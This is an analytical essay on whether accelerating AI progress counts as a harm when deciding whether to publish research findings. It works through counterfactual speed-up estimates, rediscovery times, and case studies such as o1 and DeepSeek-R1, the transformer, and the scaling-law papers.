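# Whether speeding up AI progress counts as a harm when deciding what to publish

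## Two reasons to withhold an AI finding, and the steps of the decision

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish much of what they learn, and openness has long been the norm in the field. Sometimes an author, a laboratory or a reviewer considers withholding a result. One reason is that somebody could use it to do deliberate harm. Another is that it would make AI as a whole more capable sooner, which counts against publishing only if faster progress is bad. People who agree on nearly every fact of a case can still disagree about whether speeding up progress is a reason to withhold a result, because they disagree about whether the world is better off with powerful AI early or late.

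The best-known early dispute concerned misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious uses, and several prominent researchers called the decision futile or a bid for publicity (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*).

### Terms

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as write working software or prove a theorem. A capability finding is a result that helps developers build more capable systems, such as a better architecture (the arrangement of computations inside a model) or training method. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, and being able to check that they do. Much of the worry about speed comes from the possibility that a system can be very capable but poorly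 aligned. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) treated it as a real possibility that much AI research would soon be automated, and a good part of that has since happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced code at eight times the earlier rate in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity. A more relevant figure, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, comes from a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make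 a piece of training code run faster. The best result was about three times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026.

Self-improvement both strengthens and weakens the case for withholding a finding. A finding that speeds up AI research also brings forward whatever that research discovers next, so a small speedup may grow. But developers with good research agents may quickly rediscover a withheld finding, in which case withholding it delays progress only a little.

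Both reasons for withholding a finding concern what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm directly or enable some agent to cause harm.

A misuse hazard is the risk that someone uses a published finding to do deliberate harm. An acceleration hazard is the risk that a published finding makes AI more capable sooner, and that this is harmful even if nobody misuses the finding.

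Bostrom has no separate term for acceleration. The nearest entry in his catalogue is the development hazard, where progress in a field creates new technological, organisational or economic powers that have bad consequences. That category is broader, since it includes later abuse and isn't specifically about timing. He does discuss timing in relation to military research, where he imagines a country that is far ahead of its enemies but can't keep secrets for more than about one generation of weapons. If it invents new generations faster, its lead stays the same, and both sides get weapons that make war more destructive sooner. In this example, speeding up is a mistake even if no one steals or misuses anything.

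### Two cases from late 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles information so that only the holder of a key can read it, and online banks, hospitals and messaging services depend on it. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to switch to other methods. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the flaws. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat.

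The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had a clear reason to withhold the methods, since publishing them could directly help America's adversaries. The National Security Agency has warned that these adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

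A month earlier, Anthropic had given a different reason for withholding information when it cut most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluator's study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. It said the cuts removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern was that engineers at other companies would use the information in their ordinary work, not that attackers would misuse it.

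However, Anthropic's wording does not make its motive clear. A company has a commercial interest in keeping know-how from its rivals. Bostrom would call the risk of strengthening a competitor and weakening one's own position a competitiveness hazard, whereas an acceleration hazard is a harm to the world at large. Withholding the same information serves both purposes, and an outsider cannot tell which weighed more. Laboratories could also cite misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves, which is partly why Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for publication decisions.

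The cases also differ in how the need for secrecy ends. Once organisations have moved to the new standards, the cryptographic flaws are of little use to attackers, except for reading data already stolen. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027, and the American and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031. A capability finding stops being an acceleration hazard when somebody else publishes it or when alignment methods have caught up, and nobody can predict when either will happen.

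Selective sharing also works better for the flaws than for a training method. The companies could take the flaws to the government, which could then press others to fix them. But the competent and well-meaning people who might receive a training method are the ones who would use it to build more capable AI.

### The argument for withholding on grounds of speed

The case for holding back a finding because it would speed up AI needs three premises, which for convenience can have names:

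1. Speed-up: publishing the finding makes AI progress faster than it would otherwise have been.
2. Sign: faster AI progress is worse than slower progress.
3. Balance: the harm from the speed-up outweighs what publication brings.

A little arithmetic makes their roles clearer. Let Δt be the counterfactual speed-up, meaning how many days earlier AI reaches a given level because of the publication, compared with the finding staying unpublished. Let h be the harm of each day of earlier arrival, and B the value of everything else that publication brings. The argument for withholding succeeds when

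h × Δt > B.

This is crude, since the harm of a day presumably depends on when the day falls, but it shows three ways the argument can fail. If Δt is zero, the value of h makes no difference. If h is negative, earlier is better, so the speed-up counts as a benefit. If h and Δt are both positive, a large enough B still favours publishing.

Publishing a finding doesn't speed up AI progress if others would soon have had it anyway. In the cryptographic work, for example, two companies separately found weaknesses within the same recent months. Anthropic has made a related argument about halting development altogether. Tom's Hardware reported its view that a halt by one company would change who leads without achieving anything wider. That view is convenient for a company that intends to continue, and it applies only partly to publication. A developer that continues its work but withholds a finding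 forces its rivals to work it out themselves, which may slow them down.

Withholding a finding does not slow the developer that withholds it, because that developer can still use it. Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to a METR assessment described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The company had cut evidence from that assessment that might speed up others. Withholding therefore slows AI progress only as much as it slows the developers who lack the finding. If the finder already leads the field, the most capable systems may arrive just as soon.

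Someone can accept that a publication speeds up AI progress and still reject the sign premise. The online essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* comes close to this position on language model agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps). Its author expects progress on agents to attract investment and leave less time to react to danger, yet tentatively guesses that improving their design is good on balance. This guess makes the author much less worried that information about agents will hasten progress on them, though the author would still hesitate to speed agents up on purpose, even for the sake of safety.

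The balance premise can fail even for people who think speed is harmful. The same essay favours sharing information about what AI systems can and cannot do, despite the risk of acceleration. A recent example shows why someone might agree. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's pre-training loss, a measure of how well models predict text during the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered with his own company's curves on December 4. Both men were arguing for a shared limit on the pace of AI, according to 字母榜's Chinese-language article *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026). A rival may learn something useful from such curves, but they are also the sort of evidence developers would need to agree on a limit, so a person who wants AI to slow down could reasonably want them public.

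In misuse cases nobody has to argue for the sign premise, because hardly anyone will ask whether criminals reading private messages is bad, as they might ask about faster AI progress. Whittlestone and Ovadya, whose paper deals with misuse, trace the disagreements to different beliefs about the risks (including the risk that restriction concentrates power), whether restriction works, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. Bostrom considers information that helps someone do justified harm, such as a tip that lets the police arrest a criminal, but he excludes it from his definition of an information hazard because the possibility of a harm that is a good thing is not a risk.

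This difference means the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. An author who withholds a finding because they overestimate the risk of misuse gives up the benefits of publication for little or no protection. An author who withholds it because they wrongly believe faster AI progress is harmful gives up the same benefits and also delays something good. Measuring the speed-up more precisely is little help to an author who does not know whether faster progress is good or bad.

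Many findings need both assessments. A training method that makes models much better at mathematics might speed up AI research in general and also help somebody break a cipher, so ruling out one hazard doesn't rule out the other.

### The order of the decision

After dealing with misuse separately, an author, laboratory or reviewer still has to decide whether speeding up AI progress is a reason to withhold the finding. The questions below are ordered so that easy cases are settled early.

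1. Estimate the speed-up. The comparison is with a world in which the finding exists but stays unpublished, so the estimate depends on what other developers already know and how soon they would get there alone. If the answer is close to nothing, speed gives no reason to withhold, and nobody has to settle whether progress is good. That is why this step comes before the harder one.

2. Judge its sign. Some people will conclude that faster progress is worse, others that it is better, and others that it depends on which technologies the finding speeds up and who gains from it. Many will honestly not know. That last condition, sign uncertainty, is a result in its own right and should go forward to the choice of rule, without anyone forcing it into a yes or a no.

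3. Count the cost of silence. Other researchers cannot check an unpublished result or build on it, and that includes people working on alignment. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that restriction can leave control over AI with a few wealthy research groups and nations. Insiders are poor judges of this cost. Bostrom points out that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and a laboratory that profits from its secrets has an obvious one.

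4. Choose a rule. With a rough figure for each quantity, a decision-maker can simply compare them. Without one, the choice falls to a default, and defaults differ in whom they burden with the proof. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of information are so large. The rule also has to allow for other people who hold the same finding. When any one of several holders can publish alone, the most optimistic judge decides for all, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

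5. Choose a form of release. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide this into content (what comes out), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). Partial release is already common: few researchers or laboratories always publish a complete, runnable system, often for practical or commercial reasons. The cryptography statement used all three dimensions, with the existence of the flaws made public but the methods held back, a delay before any announcement, and the government informed first. A partial release can still give a good deal away. Bostrom observes that a mere demonstration that something is possible may help others to repeat it, and that attempts at concealment can suggest to an adversary that an idea is valuable. Anyone who read the joint statement learned that current AI models can find weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

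## Estimating how much a publication speeds up AI

Nobody can observe the world in which a finding stayed unpublished, so the counterfactual speed-up is always an estimate. It is easier to make from four inputs:

- the size of the gain
- the share of frontier developers that lack the finding and would adopt it
- how soon those developers would find it themselves, or learn it through leaks and staff moves
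- how much later work builds on it

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Researchers usually express a better training method as a saving in compute, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose training efficiency triples each year, so that developers can match a given model a year later with a third of the compute. A university group then finds a method worth 1.3 times, which trains an equally good model with about 77% of the compute. Because such gains multiply, logarithms convert them into time:

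ln 1.3 / ln 3 = 0.24 years, or about 2.9 months.

Ordinary progress in methods would take that long to deliver the same saving.

The next step is to account for adoption. If there are five frontier developers, one might already use the method privately, another might be unable to fit it into its systems, and the other three might adopt it. The average gain is then 0.6 × 2.9, or about 1.7 months. This average doesn't show whether the leading developer gains anything. If the most advanced developer is the one that already had the method, the other three only get closer to it.

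If those three would have found the method on their own within six months, publication puts them ahead only during those months. Afterwards they have the method either way, so they reach a level of capability that is three years away on the same date whether or not the group published. Developers rarely all rediscover a method by a set date. If half of the developers still lacking the method find it in each six-month period, a quarter of the 1.7 months remains after one year and a sixteenth, or about three days, after two.

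The gains from follow-on research can last beyond the head start. Suppose the method lets the three adopters do 10% more research during their six months' head start. They finish it with an extra 0.6 months of progress, or about 11 days averaged over all five developers, and they keep that progress after the other two start using the method. If the extra progress also speeds up their later research, the average will rise above 11 days.

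### Computing power and the algorithmic share

The example treats better methods as the only source of progress, but developers also use more compute every year, which a paper doesn't supply. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If efficiency triples and compute quadruples each year, "effective compute" (the two multiplied together) grows twelvefold a year. A method that multiplies efficiency by 1.3 then brings a given level of AI forward by ln 1.3 / ln 12 years, or about 1.3 months, instead of the 2.9 months calculated earlier. The other figures in the example shrink by the same proportion.

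The ratio between the two answers, 44%, is the algorithmic share of progress, or the part that comes from using compute better rather than using more of it. Estimates of the share depend on how fast efficiency improves, which researchers disagree about a good deal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about three times a year from the falling price of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Later estimates tend to be higher. *From AGI to ASI* cites one of about six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from three to 60.

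Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI reviewed this evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is ten times a year, with an 80% range of two to 50. He puts little trust in any single figure, including his own earlier one, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods and data at any given date. A critic calculated that this assumption could have inflated the estimated growth rate as much as ninefold.

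The disagreement matters less here than one might expect. The table keeps compute growing fourfold a year and varies only the efficiency gain.

| Efficiency gain per year | Algorithmic share | Value of a method worth 1.3 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 1.5 months |
| 3 times | 44% | 1.3 months |
| 6 times | 56% | 1.0 month |
| 10 times | 62% | 0.9 months |
| 50 times | 74% | 0.6 months |

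Estimates of the yearly gain differ 25-fold, which changes the answer by a factor of about 2.5. Any one method saves less time when methods overall are improving faster. The middle rows fit the informal estimates of people who follow the question. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland puts the algorithmic share at 55% and quotes Ho's estimate of about 50%.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) points to a much lower share at the frontier. It compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and attributed 80–90% of frontier performance to training compute, leaving 10–20% for everything else. But its estimate of shared algorithmic progress, 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, is a little over threefold a year, which agrees with the older estimates. The share is low because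 compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best early model in the data and the best late one. That early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, was not really at the frontier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) scores it at 39.9 on a set of tests from that period, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A share of about half therefore looks more reasonable for this purpose than one of 10–20%.

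Mertens and colleagues also found that methods matter far more below the frontier than at it. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold over the period. A published method may therefore help developers of small, cheap models more than it helps whoever is about to build the most capable system.

Compute also affects how large the gain is, because some methods help only at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. Ho cites experiments in which an older design needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in small training runs and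 26 times as much in runs 30 times larger. Many other ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones. An author who has tested a method at only one size therefore doesn't really know the first input, the size of the gain.

Ho also suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better training data, and less from better algorithms. If a developer publishes a paper on how it built its data but doesn't release the data, readers get only part of the gain.

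### How soon others would find it

For a milestone more than a few months away, rediscovery time can matter more than everything else in the estimate. The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases in which several people independently made the same discovery, and concluded that discoveries are more or less inevitable once the groundwork exists. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this idea by searching 12,564 influential papers for groups of papers that had each displaced the same earlier work. They found many such groups. Their examples include Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who recast Gödel's incompleteness theorems in different ways in 1936 and 1937.

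The study also found that the number of discoverers varies far more than Merton's model predicts. A few discoveries have a great many discoverers, but most have few, so an author can't apply one average to every finding. Citations are an imperfect guide to whether two papers made the same contribution, and the study doesn't measure how long the second paper would have taken to appear without the first.

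High rates of simultaneous discovery can also overstate how often different researchers reach the same finding independently. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), 64 of 80 annotated papers counted as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those cases the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. Only 34 of the 80, or 43%, had an independent counterpart, and this is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to withhold a finding.

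AI developers seldom have to start from nothing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes methods spreading through gossip, researchers changing employers, and reconstruction from public hints. The demonstration effect that Bostrom described also helps, because it persuades rivals to put people on the problem. According to Hobbhahn and Räuker, researchers at EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, claimed that over 99% of the damage from OpenAI's GPT-3 was done the moment its paper came out. Hobbhahn and Räuker take this to mean that the paper showed such a model was feasible. The figure is rhetorical, but if a developer is going to release a product anyway, the choice is between releasing it with a paper and releasing it alone, which already reveals a lot.

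A small academic team knew the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but not the details of its architecture or training. Within seven months, the team had built a system that scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. It published on the same day that the full AlphaFold 2 paper appeared. The outline was enough to achieve most of the result, though the missing details still had some value.

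### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. It showed that results improved with more training and more thinking time, but did not explain how to reproduce them. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons.

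In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. The core of the method was to reward the model for correct answers and let it develop its own way of reaching them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the stages in order: initial training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, reinforcement learning, further training on selected outputs and other material, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

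The gain from reasoning was far larger than 1.3 times. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1's score on a test of hard science questions. The central estimate across several tests was around ten times. Part of that gain comes from the extra time o1 spends thinking when it is used, and the tests favour problems with checkable answers. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, a tenfold gain taken at face value is worth about 11 months of progress.

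If OpenAI had published its recipe in September, it could not have brought DeepSeek's R1 forward by 11 months, because DeepSeek released the model only about four months later. The speedup would have been less than those four months, since DeepSeek would still have had to train the model. Ho suggests three months as a typical length for a training run.

These four months are only a rough measure of rediscovery time. The wait might have been longer if OpenAI's announcement hadn't shown everyone where to look. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it. Other developers may have been quicker than DeepSeek. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement, which he finds believable but can't confirm.

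DeepSeek may have copied the method from o1's answers rather than working it out. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI models' outputs. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, although its base model had been trained on web pages that include AI-written text. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out copying but noted that other laboratories' replications suggest the method works without it. This seems enough to treat R1 as a real rediscovery, though one helped by a large hint.

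DeepSeek's own decision to publish looks quite different under the four inputs. OpenAI already had a method of this kind, and several other laboratories followed o1 within months, so few frontier developers stood to gain much directly. But the amount of follow-on work was enormous. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Nobody knows how much of this work would have happened without R1, because that depends on when another laboratory would have published a comparable recipe.

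More recent catch-up times are somewhat shorter. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download, took 8.5 months to match o1 on their tests, 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open models at four months since January 2026. These figures measure how long it takes to match a model, not to learn its method. They can overstate the wait for the method because matching a model also takes training time and compute. They can also understate it, because a developer can catch up by training on a rival's outputs without learning the method. A few months is a fair starting guess for a method whose results are visible in a released product, but these figures offer little guidance for a method that no product reveals.

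### Whether AI agents shorten the wait

The best evidence on whether AI research agents now speed up rediscovery is indirect. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the programs for every model. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

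Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, meaning it typically reached the same score with less than half the compute. This estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then.

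A developer trying to reproduce a rival's method is in a similar position to these agents, because it already knows from the rival's announcement what problem to solve. If experiments took up the whole six-month wait in the worked example, and agents made them 2.3 times as efficient, the wait would fall to about 2.6 months. But a developer whose research runs 2.3 times as fast also gets as much follow-on work done in 2.6 months as it used to in six, so the value of the head start from a publication doesn't fall in proportion to the wait.

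Real rediscovery is probably harder than these tasks, which came with quick, reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Frontier methods also need testing on far more than one chip. *rTaste* (2026), a study in which agents choose what to test, cites research reporting that agents often fail to complete experiments and are poor at judging when they have enough evidence.

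Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for novelty and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, and 72% of their submissions combined published components, so the result doesn't by itself show a limit specific to AI. It does suggest that an unpublished method may stay secret for longer if it depends on a new idea, because agents can already search efficiently for methods assembled from known parts.

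### Two common errors

Counting the whole gain from a publication as counterfactual overstates how much it speeds up AI. In the worked example, this would give a speedup of 2.9 months. Allowing for compute growth and for adoption by three developers out of five reduces the direct effect to about 23 days, and only for milestones in the first six months. At two years, the direct effect is a day or two, in addition to whatever follow-on work has added.

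The opposite error is to say that someone else would have made the same finding, without saying when. That is true of nearly every finding eventually, whether it would take two weeks or three years. The claim is useful only with a date, which the author can compare with the date of whatever they are worried about. If rivals would need six months, rediscovery removes most of the direct effect when the worrying capability is three years away, but almost none of it when the capability is four months away.

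## Two test cases: the transformer and the scaling-law papers

Two older papers make good test cases for this kind of estimate. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, and "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" showed in 2020 how predictably language models improve with size. Both were published openly, much of today's AI builds on them, and researchers have since tried to measure the value of such advances.

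### What the transformer paper disclosed

In 2017 the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent networks, often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token it updates an internal summary, which it needs before it can process the next token, so a passage of 500 tokens takes 500 consecutive steps. AI chips are fast because they do many calculations at once, so processing tokens in sequence leaves much of their capacity idle.

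Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with the queue. Their design, the transformer, relies on attention, which relates any token directly to any other. For each token the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with every token's key, which gives a relevance score for each. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In symbols:

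Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of each key, and softmax converts scores into weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls.

No part of this calculation has to wait for an earlier token's result. During training the whole passage is available, so the model can practise predicting every token at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from each position. A trained model still writes its answers one token at a time. Attention also takes less work than recurrence on short texts. The work grows as n² × w for attention and n × w² for recurrence, where n is the number of tokens and w is the width of the model's internal representation. For a 50-token sentence and the paper's base model, where w is 512, attention needs roughly a tenth as much work.

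On a standard English-to-German translation test, the base transformer scored 27.3 after twelve hours of training on eight chips. The best earlier system, a combination of several ConvS2S models, scored 26.4 and took about 23 times as much compute to train. "Attention Is All You Need" also listed the number of layers, the learning-rate schedule and the other settings that a competent team would need to rebuild the model.

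Most of the ideas behind the transformer were already public. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks for several years, and some had used it between tokens of the same text for summarising and reading comprehension. ByteNet, from DeepMind, and ConvS2S, from Facebook, had already replaced recurrence with convolutions, which process neighbouring tokens in parallel but need more operations to connect distant ones. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Noam Shazeer remembers hearing colleagues in a hallway propose replacing LSTMs with attention. Vaswani and his co-authors added a model that used attention alone, and evidence that it worked better.

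OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after the transformer paper. The company trained a transformer to predict the next token in a large collection of text and then adapted the model to particular tasks. Google's BERT, which learned by filling in hidden words, followed in October. Shazeer credits BERT with starting the practice of training one model at great expense and reusing it cheaply for many problems. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, in May 2020. OpenAI was quicker than Google to build very large language models with the transformer, although Google had the design first.

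### The scaling law and its correction

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger model would be better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers of different sizes and found that their loss, or prediction error, followed a power law. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. They fitted three:

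- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is compute, in days of work by a machine doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second

Each formula predicts loss from parameters, data or compute, and applies when the other two aren't holding the model back. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a fall of 5%. The formula for parameters gives a loss of 2.30 for the largest models in the study, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2. It gives 1.60 for 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. Assuming ample data and training, a company could work this out before paying for the larger model. But no one can tell from a lower loss which new skills a model will have.

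The paper also recommended that as developers' compute (C) grew, they increase model size as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and data should grow equally, each roughly with the square root of compute. They traced the error partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Most of the team's models were also very small.

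Hoffmann's team then tested the new rule at full scale. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The team's model, Chinchilla, used the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter instead of about one. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, and because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it also took much less compute to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data and disputed the confidence intervals on one of Hoffmann's three estimates, but it did not overturn the equal-growth rule.

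For two years, developers who followed Kaplan's advice built models that were too large for their training data, so early adopters gained less than the paper's results suggested. The more lasting finding was that spending more would reliably produce a better model.

### Baidu had found power laws two years earlier

That information wasn't entirely new either. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used about 50 years' worth of processor time at the Chinese company Baidu to train models on increasing amounts of data. Error fell as a power law as the data grew, in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They recommended using such curves to set accuracy targets and decide when to enlarge a dataset, and stressed that continued growth in computing was important.

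Hestness's team cited earlier work, including a 2016 speech-recognition study whose lead author, Dario Amodei, later helped guide the OpenAI paper. In September 2019, four months before the OpenAI paper, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* aimed to predict error from both model size and the amount of data. It criticized earlier studies for reporting power laws without offering a way to predict how a given model would perform.

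The general regularity was public by the end of 2017, and other researchers were close to a usable forecasting tool by 2019. Kaplan's paper added the relation to compute, a way to divide a compute budget, and evidence specific to transformers. But the 2017 Baidu paper had not set off a rush to build enormous language models, so it is hard to believe that the mathematical result alone was decisive in 2020.

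### How much compute the advances saved

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the first careful attempt to quantify this history. Using the 231 models behind the 8.4-month halving estimate mentioned earlier, they fitted a version of the Chinchilla loss formula in which the same number of parameters or tokens yields a lower loss each year. To isolate the transformer's effect, they added a term that applied only to models using it. They estimated that using the transformer was equivalent to having 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This was about a fifth of the algorithmic gains in their nine-year extrapolation, or nearly two years of progress in methods. For the Chinchilla correction, they estimated a gain equivalent to two to four times as much compute, depending on model size.

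Their method estimates the value of an invention from models that also differ in many other ways, and they warned that it couldn't give reliable figures for single innovations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead. In one set, they removed components from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

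In another set of experiments, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found the widening gap described earlier. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the compute of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers scaled on Kaplan's advice. The Chinchilla correction contributes a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

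The next table converts the savings into time, using the twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute from the previous section.

| Advance | Estimate by | Saving in compute | Time saved if nobody else had found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Ho and colleagues | 7.2 times (3.3 to 45.7) | 10 months (6 to 18) |
| Transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | 352 times, at 2023 scale | 28 months |
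| Chinchilla correction | Ho and colleagues | 2 to 4 times | 3 to 7 months |
| Chinchilla correction | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7 times | 6 months |

The 28-month estimate may be too low, because the twelvefold annual growth includes the transformer's own contribution. In Gundlach's reconstruction, everything else improved efficiency by only about 1.2 times a year. At that rate, with compute growing fourfold a year, making up a factor of 352 without transformers would have taken more than three and a half years.

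The factor of 352 is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, and extrapolating that far turns small errors in a curve's slope into very large ones. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The direction of the result seems more certain than its size. If it is right, the transformer paper helped the developers with the most compute far more than anyone else.

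### How GPT-3 spread

Compute savings show how valuable a method is, but not how long rivals would have gone without it. The best evidence on that delay is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. For this report, Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models in 2022, using public records and exchanges with about 30 experts.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but didn't announce it for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, came 23 months after GPT-3's publication. It was also the first comparable model whose parameters outside researchers could download, subject to approval. EleutherAI, the open-model group, had tried to replicate GPT-3 earlier but never got enough chips.

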